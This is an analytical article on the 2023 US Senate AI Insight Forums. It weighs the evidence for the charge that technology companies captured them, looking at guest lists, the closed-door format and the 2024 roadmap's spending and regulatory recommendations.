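# Schumer's 2023 AI Insight Forums and the objection that industry captured them

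## What were the AI Insight Forums, and what does it mean to say that industry captured them?

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed-door meetings on artificial intelligence policy that four United States senators held between 13 September and 6 December 2023. Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader, convened them with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. More than 150 people took part, including company heads, investors, academics, union leaders and civil rights advocates. On 15 May 2024 the four senators, under the name Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 31-page policy roadmap based on the meetings.

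Critics said that the forums gave technology companies too much influence over rules that might bind them, kept the public out, and used up time in which Congress could have legislated. The organisers answered that they had brought opposed interests together to speak frankly, and that senators needed to learn about AI before they could write sensible law. Political scientists call what the critics alleged "regulatory capture", and people who use the term in argument usually don't notice how much proof it requires.

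### Why Schumer wanted something other than hearings

The majority leader heads the larger party in the Senate and controls the chamber's timetable, so few bills reach a vote against his wishes, but other people do most of the writing. A bill normally goes first to the committee that covers its subject, whose members question witnesses in public, amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills then need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, which blocks a vote by prolonging debate. Schumer's side held 51 seats in 2023 and Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, so an AI law needed support from both parties.

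Schumer announced the forums on 21 June 2023 in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He offered "one part on framework, one part on process", according to the CSIS (2023) transcript. He called the framework SAFE Innovation. The letters stand for security (of the country and of workers' livelihoods), accountability (for abuses such as tracking children or biased hiring, and towards artists whose work others use), foundations (democratic ones, above all elections) and explainability (a user's ability to find out why a system gave one answer and not another). He ranked innovation above all four, as the "North Star", and justified safeguards partly by arguing that a public that thought AI unsafe would bring innovation to a halt. He proposed no statutory text, and much of the speech consisted of questions, including how to keep competition open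 to everyone, "not just the few, big, powerful companies".

Schumer argued that hearings were essential but would not suffice. He said that AI changed too fast, that Congress had almost no history of legislating on it, and that hearings in which each member asks questions for five minutes at a time, on different issues, would not produce the right policies. The Working Group later added that AI does not fall neatly within any one committee's jurisdiction.

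The complaint about hearings is plausible, because five-minute turns seldom let two witnesses argue with each other. The appeal to speed is harder to understand. Schumer promised "years of work in a matter of months", but he also said that the committee chairs would develop proposals after hearing from the forums, which added a stage before the existing ones. He insisted that committees must remain the "key drivers" of AI policy and keep holding hearings, and they did. The day before the first forum, a Judiciary subcommittee took public testimony on AI legislation, and two other committees held AI hearings that week.

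The four senators began with three briefings for their colleagues in the summer of 2023, the last of them a classified session for the whole Senate. The forums followed in the autumn.

### How the nine forums ran

| Forum | Date (2023) | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Inaugural forum |
| 2 | 24 October | Supporting US innovation in AI |
| 3 | 1 November | AI and the workforce |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses of AI |
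| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright |
| 8 | 6 December | Safeguarding against AI risks |
| 9 | 6 December | National security |

The first forum was by far the largest. It ran for six hours in two sessions, VentureBeat reported, and its guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others about whether to regulate AI* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) reports that each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and that Schumer and Rounds then led a group discussion. With some two dozen speakers, the opening statements would have taken little more than an hour, so the two senators had considerable control over what was discussed for the rest of the day. Schumer asked whether government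 should have a role in overseeing AI, and by his account every guest raised a hand. The question was so general that agreeing did not commit anyone to a particular policy. The companies disagreed about licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before building or releasing certain systems. IBM's chief executive opposed it, though other companies in the room were in favour.

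More than 65 senators came to that first meeting. They could not ask questions, as Miller (2023) noted in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, a running record kept for the news site Tech Policy Press. Schumer had said in July that he wanted the experts to talk to one another while senators and staff "just listen". In a hearing, by contrast, the elected members ask questions and the witnesses answer on the record.

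Later sessions were shorter and looser. The second lasted three hours. By the fourth, sixteen guests shared two hours, which gave them an average of seven and a half minutes each if no senator spoke. Guests could speak more freely than witnesses at a hearing, and raised a hand when they wanted to come in, but some felt rushed. Dominique Harrison, a specialist in racial equity and technology, told Miller that she had no time to raise her hand again to discuss bias in lending. The organisers usually split the two hours between a problem and its remedies, or between two related subjects. At the eighth forum, the first hour covered risks and the second covered ways of reducing them. Schumer opened it by asking each of the seventeen guests to state, in thirty seconds or less, a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", their personal odds that highly capable AI would end badly or well. Several refused to answer.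 Only two senators besides the hosts attended any part of that session, and five came to the next one, on national security, though congressional staff also sat in.

The press and the public could not attend any of the nine forums. The organisers published guest lists, Schumer's opening remarks, and many of the guests' written statements. The Office of Sen. Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* has entries for most of the speakers, and the office put up similar pages for later sessions. The roadmap's appendix has a paragraph on each forum, but it attributes opinions to "some participants" or "many participants" and never to a named person. Outsiders depended on what guests chose to tell reporters about the discussions themselves. They can therefore establish fairly well who attended and what guests submitted in writing, but only partly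 who pressed for what in the discussions or whom the senators found persuasive.

### What capture means, and what would show it

The most careful definition of capture comes from two Harvard scholars, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They define it, as quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, as a process, or the result of one, in which regulation, "in law or application", consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's interests "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Showing capture therefore requires evidence that policy shifted in the industry's favour at the public's expense, and that the industry's own efforts caused the shift.

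Each part of that definition fits the forums awkwardly. They were meetings in a legislature and made no rules. The words "in law" leave room for legislation, though, and other writers explicitly apply the idea to lawmakers. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) describes capture as a process in which industries come to dominate the agencies or legislative bodies that are supposed to oversee them. "Consistently or repeatedly" is a worse fit, because nine meetings and one document are a single episode, which could at most be part of a longer pattern.

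People on opposite sides of a policy dispute will describe the public interest differently. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring policy against the purposes of statutes that Congress has already passed, but in 2023 there was no general AI statute. The best available substitute is to compare what the different groups of guests asked for with what the senators then recommended. This comparison is rough, because a proposal from a union or a civil rights group is not necessarily in the public interest. Carpenter also treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong, so whether industry captured the forums need not be a yes-or-no question.

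Most accusations of capture fail to establish causation. Carpenter and Moss compare them to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard a father and son quarrelling bitterly a few days before the father's death. Detectives would want to talk to the son, but no court would convict him on the quarrel alone. Similarly, access to senators is a reason to look further, but not proof of capture. It also matters what the senators would have done without the companies' advice, and at least one of them already had firm views. Young told Jalonick and O'Brien that he had joined largely to make sure that Congress acted, but not "more boldly or over-broadly than the circumstances require". A cautious roadmap with his name on it might be partly the result of lobbying, or it might simply reflect what he already thought.

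Some writers use a much looser definition of capture. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) says that letting large AI firms significantly influence policy can itself be a form of capture. The forums come close to meeting that definition because of who was invited. But it also covers nearly every consultation in which a large company is persuasive, including those where the company is right. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes industry participation, which it calls an important part of making policy, from capture, which participation can cause. It is more useful to test the forums against the stricter definition.

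### Two different accusations

People who said that industry had captured the forums meant different things. One version of the objection is that companies use their access to weaken or delay rules. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mainly feared this kind of capture, in which the United States ends up with weak AI regulation or none.

In the other version of the objection, large companies want regulation that hurts their smaller rivals more than it hurts them. The economist George Stigler gave the classic statement of this idea in 1971, when he wrote that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it run for their benefit. In Dickinson's account of how this might work in technology, lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to the firms that have it, and those firms recommend their own internal practices as the standard for everyone. A company with a large legal department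 can absorb the cost of complying, but a start-up may not be able to. In AI, licensing is the obvious candidate for such a rule, since an established developer can afford an application process that would stop a newcomer.

The evidence that technology firms behave this way is mixed. Dickinson cites California's 2018 privacy law, which he says industry groups lobbied to shape rather than defeat. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is sceptical of a central AI regulator, nonetheless describes the industry as "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. At the eighth forum, guests discussed whether alarm about AI was partly an attempt by companies such as OpenAI to shut others out of the business, and attendees told Miller that the group quickly dismissed the idea. Their dismissal is weak evidence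 against it, because OpenAI and Anthropic each had a representative there.

The two accusations imply nearly opposite roadmaps. If companies were using the forums to escape regulation, the roadmap should contain few binding duties. If the largest companies were using them to keep out competitors, it should contain demanding duties, with licensing or something similar prominent among them. A critic can argue that different companies wanted different things, and the disagreement over licences at the first forum supports this, but no single recommendation can confirm both accusations.

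### The objection as four claims

Put in a form that evidence can bear on, the objection comes to this:

1. Companies had more say in the forums than other groups did.
2. Closing the meetings to the press and public increased that advantage.
3. The roadmap favoured companies as a result.
4. The exercise delayed binding law.

Each of these claims could be true or false independently of the others. Companies might have dominated every session without changing any senator's mind. Meeting behind closed doors might have helped the weaker side, if executives conceded things in private that they would have denied on camera. A roadmap that the industry liked would count towards capture only if the industry's efforts had produced it, which is why the words "as a result" are so important.

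Delay is hard to attribute to capture. Carpenter and Moss warn against using capture to explain a lack of legal change when the ordinary obstacles of American government, such as the filibuster and the two-chamber Congress, would explain it equally well. They make this point about the failure to repeal old regulations, but it also applies to the failure to pass new ones. To blame the forums for the absence of an AI law, a critic has to identify a bill that had a realistic chance of passing in 2023 or 2024 and lost that chance because senators were waiting for Schumer's process to finish.

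## Did companies have more say in the forums than everyone else?

Technology companies were a majority at the first forum but a minority at most of the later ones. Miller put their share of the first guest list at around 60 per cent. VentureBeat listed the 22 announced guests, nine of whom were running technology companies at the time. Counting Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, who had once run Microsoft and Google, and Jack Clark, who had co-founded the AI developer Anthropic, brings the total to 12, or 55 per cent. Adding the heads of the aerospace and film trade associations brings it to 14, or 64 per cent.

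The other eight were three union presidents, the heads of two civil rights organisations, the founders of two nonprofits concerned with technology's harms, and Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Lazzaro (2023) was therefore wrong to write, in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, that the first session's guests were all powerful technology executives, and the error makes the imbalance look worse than it was.

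Miller counted 108 guests over the first six forums: 44 from industry (41 per cent), nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. Views varied within both of the two largest groups, so their similar sizes don't mean that two opposing sides were evenly matched. Miller's civil society group includes unions and civil rights organisations, but also think tanks, some of which want less regulation than many companies do. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute, a guest at the fifth forum, told Miller that existing laws already dealt with many of the concerns about AI in elections. Businesses also wanted different things. At the seventh forum, the president of the NewsGuild union said that publishers and broadcasters shared his complaint about AI developers copying news stories to train their models.

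The balance also varied by subject. At the workforce forum, five of the 15 guests came from unions and four from companies. At the ninth forum, on national security, the guests came largely from technology and defence firms, alongside two civil liberties groups (the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice) and one union. Miller judged this forum perhaps the least balanced of the series.

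### Why the totals differ

| Forum | Guests in press lists | Senators who came |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | more than 60, hosts included |
| 2 | 21 | about 20, hosts included |
| 3 | 15 | no count from Miller |
| 4 | 16 | no count from Miller |
| 5 and 6 (same day) | 18 and 16 | 11 besides the hosts, at one or both |
| 7 | 19 | 5 besides the hosts |
| 8 | 17 | 2 besides the hosts |
| 9 | 21 | 5 besides the hosts |

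The guest column adds up to 165, the total that Lazzaro gives, but it counts four people twice. Schmidt, Alex Karp of the data company Palantir and Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association attended the first and ninth forums, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, attended the second and eighth.

The roadmap's appendix has 174 entries. The nine extra names all belong to the first forum, for which the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group listed 31 people. Axios reported that Schumer had asked guests who would miss the afternoon session to send a high-ranking deputy, which probably explains the additions. All nine came from organisations already on the guest list, among them Microsoft, Meta and Tesla. Including them, and counting Schmidt's policy group as industry, raises the business share of the first forum to 21 of 31, or 68 per cent.

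Industry's share of the guests depends more on how they are classified than on which list is used. At the second forum, eight of the 21 guests (38 per cent) ran or financed companies. Three were investors (Marc Andreessen, John Doerr and Steve Case) and five came from Cohere, Stripe, Micron, AbSci and Altana. Two more guests are hard to place. Austin Carson ran SeedAI, a nonprofit that Miller groups with AI companies. Ylli Bajraktari ran the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit policy group that Schmidt founded and chairs. Counting both as industry-linked raises the share to 10 of 21 (48 per cent), still short of a majority. The case for including Bajraktari is fairly good because Schmidt founded his organisation, but the case for Carson rests mostly on Miller's label.

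### Who had the senators' attention

The September forum had the most executives and also drew by far the most senators. Attendance then fell, and the sessions on elections and on privacy, where advocacy groups were well represented, drew eleven senators in total, not counting the hosts. Most senators who attended any forum therefore probably heard the September guests and little else. This supports the critics better than the overall guest count does, although the union and civil rights leaders at that forum had the same three minutes each as Elon Musk.

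Attendance also became lopsided by party. In *Senator Schumer Opening Remarks, Fourth AI Insight Forum* (2023), Schumer said he was proud of the bipartisan turnout so far. Apart from Rounds and Young, the only Republican on Miller's lists for the next five forums is Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, who came to the national security session. Any AI law would need Republican votes, so this was a weakness whether or not companies had too much influence.

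But about 60 Senate staff also attended at least part of the second forum, VentureBeat reported. Mike Capps, head of the AI company Howso and a guest at the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that he saw around 80 congressional staff taking intense notes. Staff do much of the detailed work on bills, so the guests' arguments could have reached further than the low attendance by senators suggests.

Nobody published speaking times, and the evidence on who spoke most is anecdotal. Several people at the fourth forum told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, chief executive of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of airtime. He described how Ukraine used the software to identify Russian soldiers and how investigators used it to find child predators. A labour leader replied that facial recognition had also been used to watch workers and unmask protesters. Miller attributes Ton-That's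 prominence partly to the loose format and partly to his subject, which took up much of that day's discussion. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* reports that the advocacy group Fight for the Future had objected to his invitation and that Schumer did not answer questions about it.

At the session where Dominique Harrison ran short of time, guests from financial institutions dwelt on the benefits of AI in banking. But others besides critics of business were short of time too. Margaret Mitchell, who worked for the AI company Hugging Face, answered "EVERYTHING" when Miller asked what else she wished the group had discussed. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had advised the White House, wanted the second forum to spend more time on specific regulatory frameworks. He also told VentureBeat that the lack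 of a forum devoted to civil rights "continues to be a problem". The organisers never added one, though civil rights came up at several sessions.

The clearest evidence of a single guest's influence involves Schmidt. After the first forum, Schumer told reporters that a participant had proposed $32 billion for AI innovation. Rumman Chowdhury, head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, identified that participant as Schmidt, according to Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023). The figure later appeared in the roadmap. At the ninth forum, Schumer asked Schmidt his first few questions. Schmidt called for more government money to speed up military and intelligence AI, as did most of the technology representatives there. By Miller's account, the group spent little time on whether such spending was wise. Matthew Biggs, the only union president present,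 objected and asked for strict oversight of how the government spent "billions and billions of taxpayer dollars".

### The dispute over closed doors

The best-known critics were senators. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat and a member of Schumer's leadership team, said that technology billionaires who wanted rules to protect their near-monopolies should lobby for those rules in public. In the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023), she contrasted the forum with a hearing, where senators can ask tough questions and witnesses sometimes testify under oath. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*, she had also complained that nobody would be there to push back against the industry.

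Rounds replied that the guests "compete with one another" and disagreed about what to do. They did disagree, most visibly over licensing, but competitors can still share an interest in light regulation. The better answer to Warren's point about pushback is that union and civil rights leaders also attended. Schumer had made that case in *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, where he promised sceptics from labour, civil rights groups and the industry itself, and called "balance" one of the organisers' watchwords. Bernie Sanders, who is no friendlier to large corporations than Warren, saw nothing wrong with bringing people together to exchange ideas.

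Warren's objection about questions was stronger. At the morning session of the first forum, which the 60-odd senators attended, everyone but the hosts had to submit questions in writing. Rounds said that closing the meeting would prevent "grandstanding" for the cameras and make senators comfortable asking about a subject they might not know well, according to NBC News Clone's *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*, an unofficial copy of an NBC News report. His defence makes little sense for a session in which nearly all the senators had to stay silent.

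It fits the later sessions better. Capps told Lazzaro that the senators at the seventh forum asked strong, well-informed questions, and that the absence of cameras helped because nobody was performing for television. He was a company head and the meeting had gone well for him, but his account is specific. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said after the first forum that she had expected a "nothingburger" and "learned a lot". Her remark counters the charge that the meeting was useless, but she could have learned a lot even if it was one-sided.

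Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech", as Jalonick and O'Brien reported. He dismissed the guests from outside the industry as a ploy to improve appearances. Young asked in return whom Hawley and Warren would add to the list. Fight for the Future had already called for more Black, brown, disabled and queer human rights organisations, Axios reported, and more than 70 artists who used generative AI had written to Schumer asking for a voice.

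Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who had proposed licences for high-risk AI with Hawley, also replied to him, saying that the forums were not replacing the committees. He told the Washington Examiner that he had met Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, before Smith testified publicly at Blumenthal's hearing. Executives of large companies evidently get private meetings with senators whether or not anyone holds a forum, but at a forum they at least have to make their case in front of a union president.

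Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry, estimated that the people at the first forum had a combined net worth of $550 billion. She found it hard to see how they could represent the broader public. The total is a poor measure of balance, because a few very rich guests account for most of it and ten more union leaders would barely have changed it. Raji, the only academic invited, told Jalonick and O'Brien that there had been "a lot of care" to make the conversation balanced, "or as balanced as it could be". She added that what mattered was whom the senators would listen to afterwards.

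In June 2023, before any forum had met, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses governments' AI policies, wrote to Schumer to object to the closed briefings for senators. It argued that Congress should work in the open and hold public hearings. Schumer answered such complaints by saying that Congress was already doing so. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate's First AI Insight Forum*, he counted at least eight AI hearings by early September and said that the forums would give the committees knowledge they could use to draft legislation. The Working Group, which included Heinrich, later wrote that it had wanted an "unvarnished discussion" among people who seldom talk to one another. Venkatasubramanian told VentureBeat that guests can be more direct in private, but that "there's no accountability for what's said".

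It is hard to tell whether privacy made participants more candid. The remarks reported from the first forum sounded much like what the same people said in public, though franker exchanges may have gone unreported. Confino (2023), in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, observed that the executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests, with Mark Zuckerberg, for example, praising the open release of models, which was Meta's strategy. One attendee would speak to Fortune (2023) about the discussion only anonymously, because of the forum's rules. Schumer told reporters on the day of the first forum that later ones could be open to the public, according to Axios, but none was.

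### Suspicion at the eighth forum

Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told Miller that guests at the session on catastrophic risk raised the subject of capture themselves but quickly dismissed the idea that AI "alarmism" was an attempt at it. Omaar was not an alarmist herself. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about grandiose and uncertain claims.

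When Schumer asked guests for their odds of catastrophe, several said zero. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, told Miller that this group "coincided almost perfectly" with those who had a financial interest because they worked for AI companies or invested in them. He was "a little surprised" that senators had invited people with a stake in denying extreme risk to discuss it.

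If Russell remembered the answers correctly, the pattern is worth taking seriously, but it could also arise innocently because people who think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it or build it. Seven of the 17 guests came from companies or investment firms, and their interests differed. OpenAI and Anthropic might gain from strict rules that they could afford to follow, while the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which also sent a partner, backs start-ups that such rules could hurt. If senators had excluded everyone with money at stake, they would have lost the people who knew most about the newest systems, but they could have asked guests to declare their interests before giving odds.

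### Would open hearings have been different?

Warren and Hawley assumed that public hearings would have put more pressure on companies. Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Leach studied six public hearings on AI oversight that Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines from the testimony by theme.

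Leach found that senators repeated three ideas promoted by industry witnesses: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies must lead it to protect American values. She argues that senators tended to drop the industry's own caveats. For example, Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company hoped to help cure cancer one day but current systems could not. At a later hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

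The witnesses in Leach's table also came from a narrower range of groups than the forums' guests. Eight of the 21, or 38 per cent, were from the technology industry alone, close to Miller's 41 per cent for the first six forums. Three more combined industry with academic or research work, and two had left industry jobs. By Leach's classification, none of the 21 were in civil society when they testified. None represented a union, whereas Miller counted 13 union guests in the first seven forums.

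The study is weaker on who influenced whom. Leach coded the testimony alone and quotes selected passages without reporting how often each idea came up. She set out to look for industry-dominated ways of thinking, which made her more likely to find them. She writes that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, which does not match her own table. She quotes an executive of the chip maker Nvidia on the AI "genie" being out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey saying much the same, as an example of a senator using an industry metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Booker may have picked up the idea from industry somewhere else, or he may already have believed it.

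The same subcommittee's hearings are also a reason not to infer too much from a guest list. Three of the six witnesses at its first two hearings worked for OpenAI, IBM and Anthropic, and Blumenthal said that testimony from such witnesses had helped shape the framework he and Hawley then published. That framework would have required AI developers to register with an independent oversight body. This was much stricter than most companies wanted, although Altman had endorsed the idea of a regulator. Anyone who suspects that the companies steered Blumenthal can read the transcripts and argue the point, as Leach did, but no one outside the room can check the forums in the same way.

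## Did the 2024 roadmap give companies what they wanted?

The four senators described the spending they wanted in much more detail than the rules. They urged Congress to raise federal spending on AI outside defence to at least $32 billion a year "as soon as possible", and to fill the gap until then with emergency appropriations, which Congress grants on top of the regular budget. They named agencies that should get the money and listed twelve purposes for it, including chip research, prize competitions and a shared computing resource for researchers. They listed another twelve for defence without giving a total, but Schumer said at the launch that defence would probably need as much again, according to Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map* (2024).

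Some early reports got the $32 billion figure wrong. Jalonick (2024), in *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, gave it as a three-year total. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wrote "per year", and its appendix lists $8 billion for fiscal 2024, $16 billion for 2025, and $32 billion for 2026 and every year after that. The first three years would have cost $56 billion. In fiscal 2020, federal agencies spent about $1 billion on such research, according to an estimate quoted in the American Institute of Physics's science policy news.

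On rules, the senators mostly asked committees to think about whether to write any.

| Subject | What the senators asked for |
|---|---|
| Bias | Committees should "explore" how AI affects parts of the population differently |
| Liability | Consider whether developers, deployers and users need new or clearer standards |
| Training data | Evaluate whether there is a need for transparency requirements |
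| Testing before release | Work out which circumstances would justify requiring it |
| Social scoring | Consider a ban |
| Child sexual abuse material | Develop legislation that covers AI-generated images |
| Privacy | The senators "support" a strong, comprehensive federal law |

Four senators cannot give orders to their colleagues, so the roadmap's wording had to be gentle, and even its funding requests begin with "encourages". The funding requests stand out because they left committees little to decide, specifying the amount, the agencies and sometimes the bill. But a committee that followed the advice on liability would first have to decide whether there was a problem.

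The senators praised all or part of six pending bills, which they cited by number. Three concerned the research resource and the prize competitions. Of the others, one would let small businesses spend federally backed loans on software, one would collect data on automation and jobs, and one would order a study of gaps in financial regulation. None of the provisions they praised would have placed a duty on a company that develops AI. On the day they published the roadmap, the Senate Rules Committee was considering three bills on AI in elections, including a ban on deceptive deepfakes of federal candidates. The roadmap's page on elections does not name any of them.

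Other parts of the roadmap were less comfortable for industry. The senators wanted a federal privacy law covering data brokers and "data minimization", or limits on how much personal information a company collects. Some companies also want a federal law, because one national standard is easier to follow than many state ones. The senators did not say whether theirs should override stricter state laws. They asked for money for the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They also wanted committees to consider a risk regime based on what a system can do, though one that should protect proprietary information and allow continued innovation.

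The roadmap's most drastic idea was in the chapter on national security. The senators asked committees to work out when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should treat it as classified, much as the Energy Department treats nuclear weapons information. Developers seem unlikely to have lobbied for that. In the meantime, the senators encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards", which left the industry to set those standards.

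### Who liked it and who didn't

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, praised the roadmap and promised that the company would "help bring this roadmap to life". *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) recorded his reaction alongside about twenty statements from experts and advocates. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was pleased that the senators had left out "AI scaremongering" and a single federal agency to regulate AI. Hodan Omaar, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, thought the spending would help keep the United States ahead and that Congress was learning from Europe's mistake of regulating too strictly, but she wanted more on getting businesses and government to adopt AI. *Charting a Bipartisan Course* (2024), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, also welcomed the absence of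 research pauses and "complex licensing systems".

Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian had both attended the second forum and worked on the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting people from harmful automated systems. Nelson said that a year of closed-door work had produced a roadmap without corporate accountability or protection for basic rights. She also described it as "whittled down by compromise", which is a different explanation from capture. *Senate AI group punts on regulation* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that Venkatasubramanian said he felt "betrayed" after taking part in good faith. He objected that the senators wanted to spend heavily on defence and narrow technical research, although many guests had asked for research into how AI affects people and institutions.

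Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said the law should require notice when AI helps make a decision about someone, audits for discrimination, and the option to have a human decide instead. He also worried that the senators backed more AI for defence and intelligence agencies with almost no binding safeguards.

The shadow report, Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), followed on 20 May. EPIC (2024), a privacy group that helped to write it, counted 53 organisations and individuals behind it, including itself. The report collects 206 sources under eleven headings, from racial justice to climate change, to show that Congress had enough evidence to legislate before the forums began. The contributors called it "futile" to analyse the roadmap closely, because they thought the process behind it had served companies throughout. Their main complaint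 about the roadmap's content was that the senators had pledged $32 billion of public money without committing to any safeguards.

On spending, however, the roadmap and the shadow report have a good deal in common. In *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy*, Hendrix (2024) raised this with some of the report's contributors, and Nasser Eledroos of the civil rights group Color of Change agreed. Sarah Myers West doubted that public investment would open up the industry and wanted it to have a clearer public purpose. She also said that the money would very likely benefit the few large firms that already dominate AI. She may be right about some of the money, since researchers have to buy chips and cloud computing. But the agencies on the senators' list also fund universities and national laboratories, so how much companies gained would depend on conditions that the senators left others to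 set.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group whose president had attended the sixth forum, welcomed the roadmap's support for a privacy law and its attention to deepfakes, but wanted a specialist digital regulator and stronger action on competition. A few days later it endorsed the shadow report's criticism of an "industry-centric approach" but still called the roadmap an important step forward. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a guest at the first forum, called the roadmap a "first small step" that put too much weight on innovation and industry.

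Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, had the opposite worry. He liked the plans for training workers and clarifying existing rules, but thought the senators had taken "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks" too seriously. He pointed to possible export controls on AI and the comparison with nuclear secrets. Those measures would restrict the biggest AI developers most, which makes it harder to argue that those developers dictated the text.

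### Were the critics right about the text?

Some critics of the roadmap overstated their case. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future said that companies such as Clearview AI, Microsoft and Amazon "got far more air time" than human rights groups and policy experts. No one can check the comparison without published speaking times, but the roadmap's appendix lists no one from Amazon at any of the nine forums. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said that the senators had simply warned against regulations that would "impede innovation". The senators wrote that transparency requirements should "not inhibit innovation", which is a narrower point, and the phrase Radsch quoted does not appear in the roadmap. But she was right that they never mentioned the concentration of the AI market in a few companies, though they did ask committees to help start-ups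 compete.

Just before the senators acknowledge that "some have concerns" about bias, they ask committees to find gaps in how existing law applies to AI and to draft language to close them, if necessary with case-by-case requirements for high-risk uses. Venzke quoted the acknowledgment as if they had said nothing else on the subject. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix. His count is correct if it includes "biased", but it slightly understates the senators' attention to the problem, because they also call for "accurate and representative data" in finance and health care.

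The shadow report's claim that the environment was "entirely left out" is nearly right. The roadmap has two short items on energy, but neither mentions the climate. One is about surveying the electricity use of data centres, and the other is about meeting AI's demand for power while competing with China and keeping costs down. Venkatasubramanian's complaint that the senators ignored the Biden administration's work is also largely right. They referred to forthcoming guidance and reports from the executive branch, but did not name the Blueprint or President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

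Even with these corrections, the critics are right on their central point that the senators were specific about spending and vague about most duties. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals that was not campaigning for either side, also found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails". Schumer explained that AI was changing too quickly to regulate easily and that the senators "didn't want to rush this". Lazzaro pointed out that they were willing to rush the $32 billion in spending.

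### Where the $32 billion came from

The roadmap's spending target was more than two years old when the forums began, although it may look like the best evidence that a guest with industry ties got his way. Eric Schmidt reportedly proposed it at the first forum, and eight months later it was the most prominent number in the roadmap. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), a chapter of the final report of the commission that Schmidt chaired, had recommended doubling federal AI research funding outside defence each year, from a base of $1 billion, until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* gives the amounts as $2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 billion for fiscal 2022 to 2026, and the senators' appendix repeats the last three exactly. The target is the result of five doublings, and the commission called all its figures "initial estimates".

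Industry was well represented on the commission. VentureBeat reported that its members included executives of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the NSCAI's list of commissioners shows that members of Congress and cabinet secretaries nominated them. One was Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business. Amazon therefore had a say in the roadmap's most expensive recommendation, but it got that say years earlier and by a different route from the one Greer had in mind. Yll Bajraktari, whom the NSCAI's *Staff List* names as the commission's executive director, attended the first two forums.

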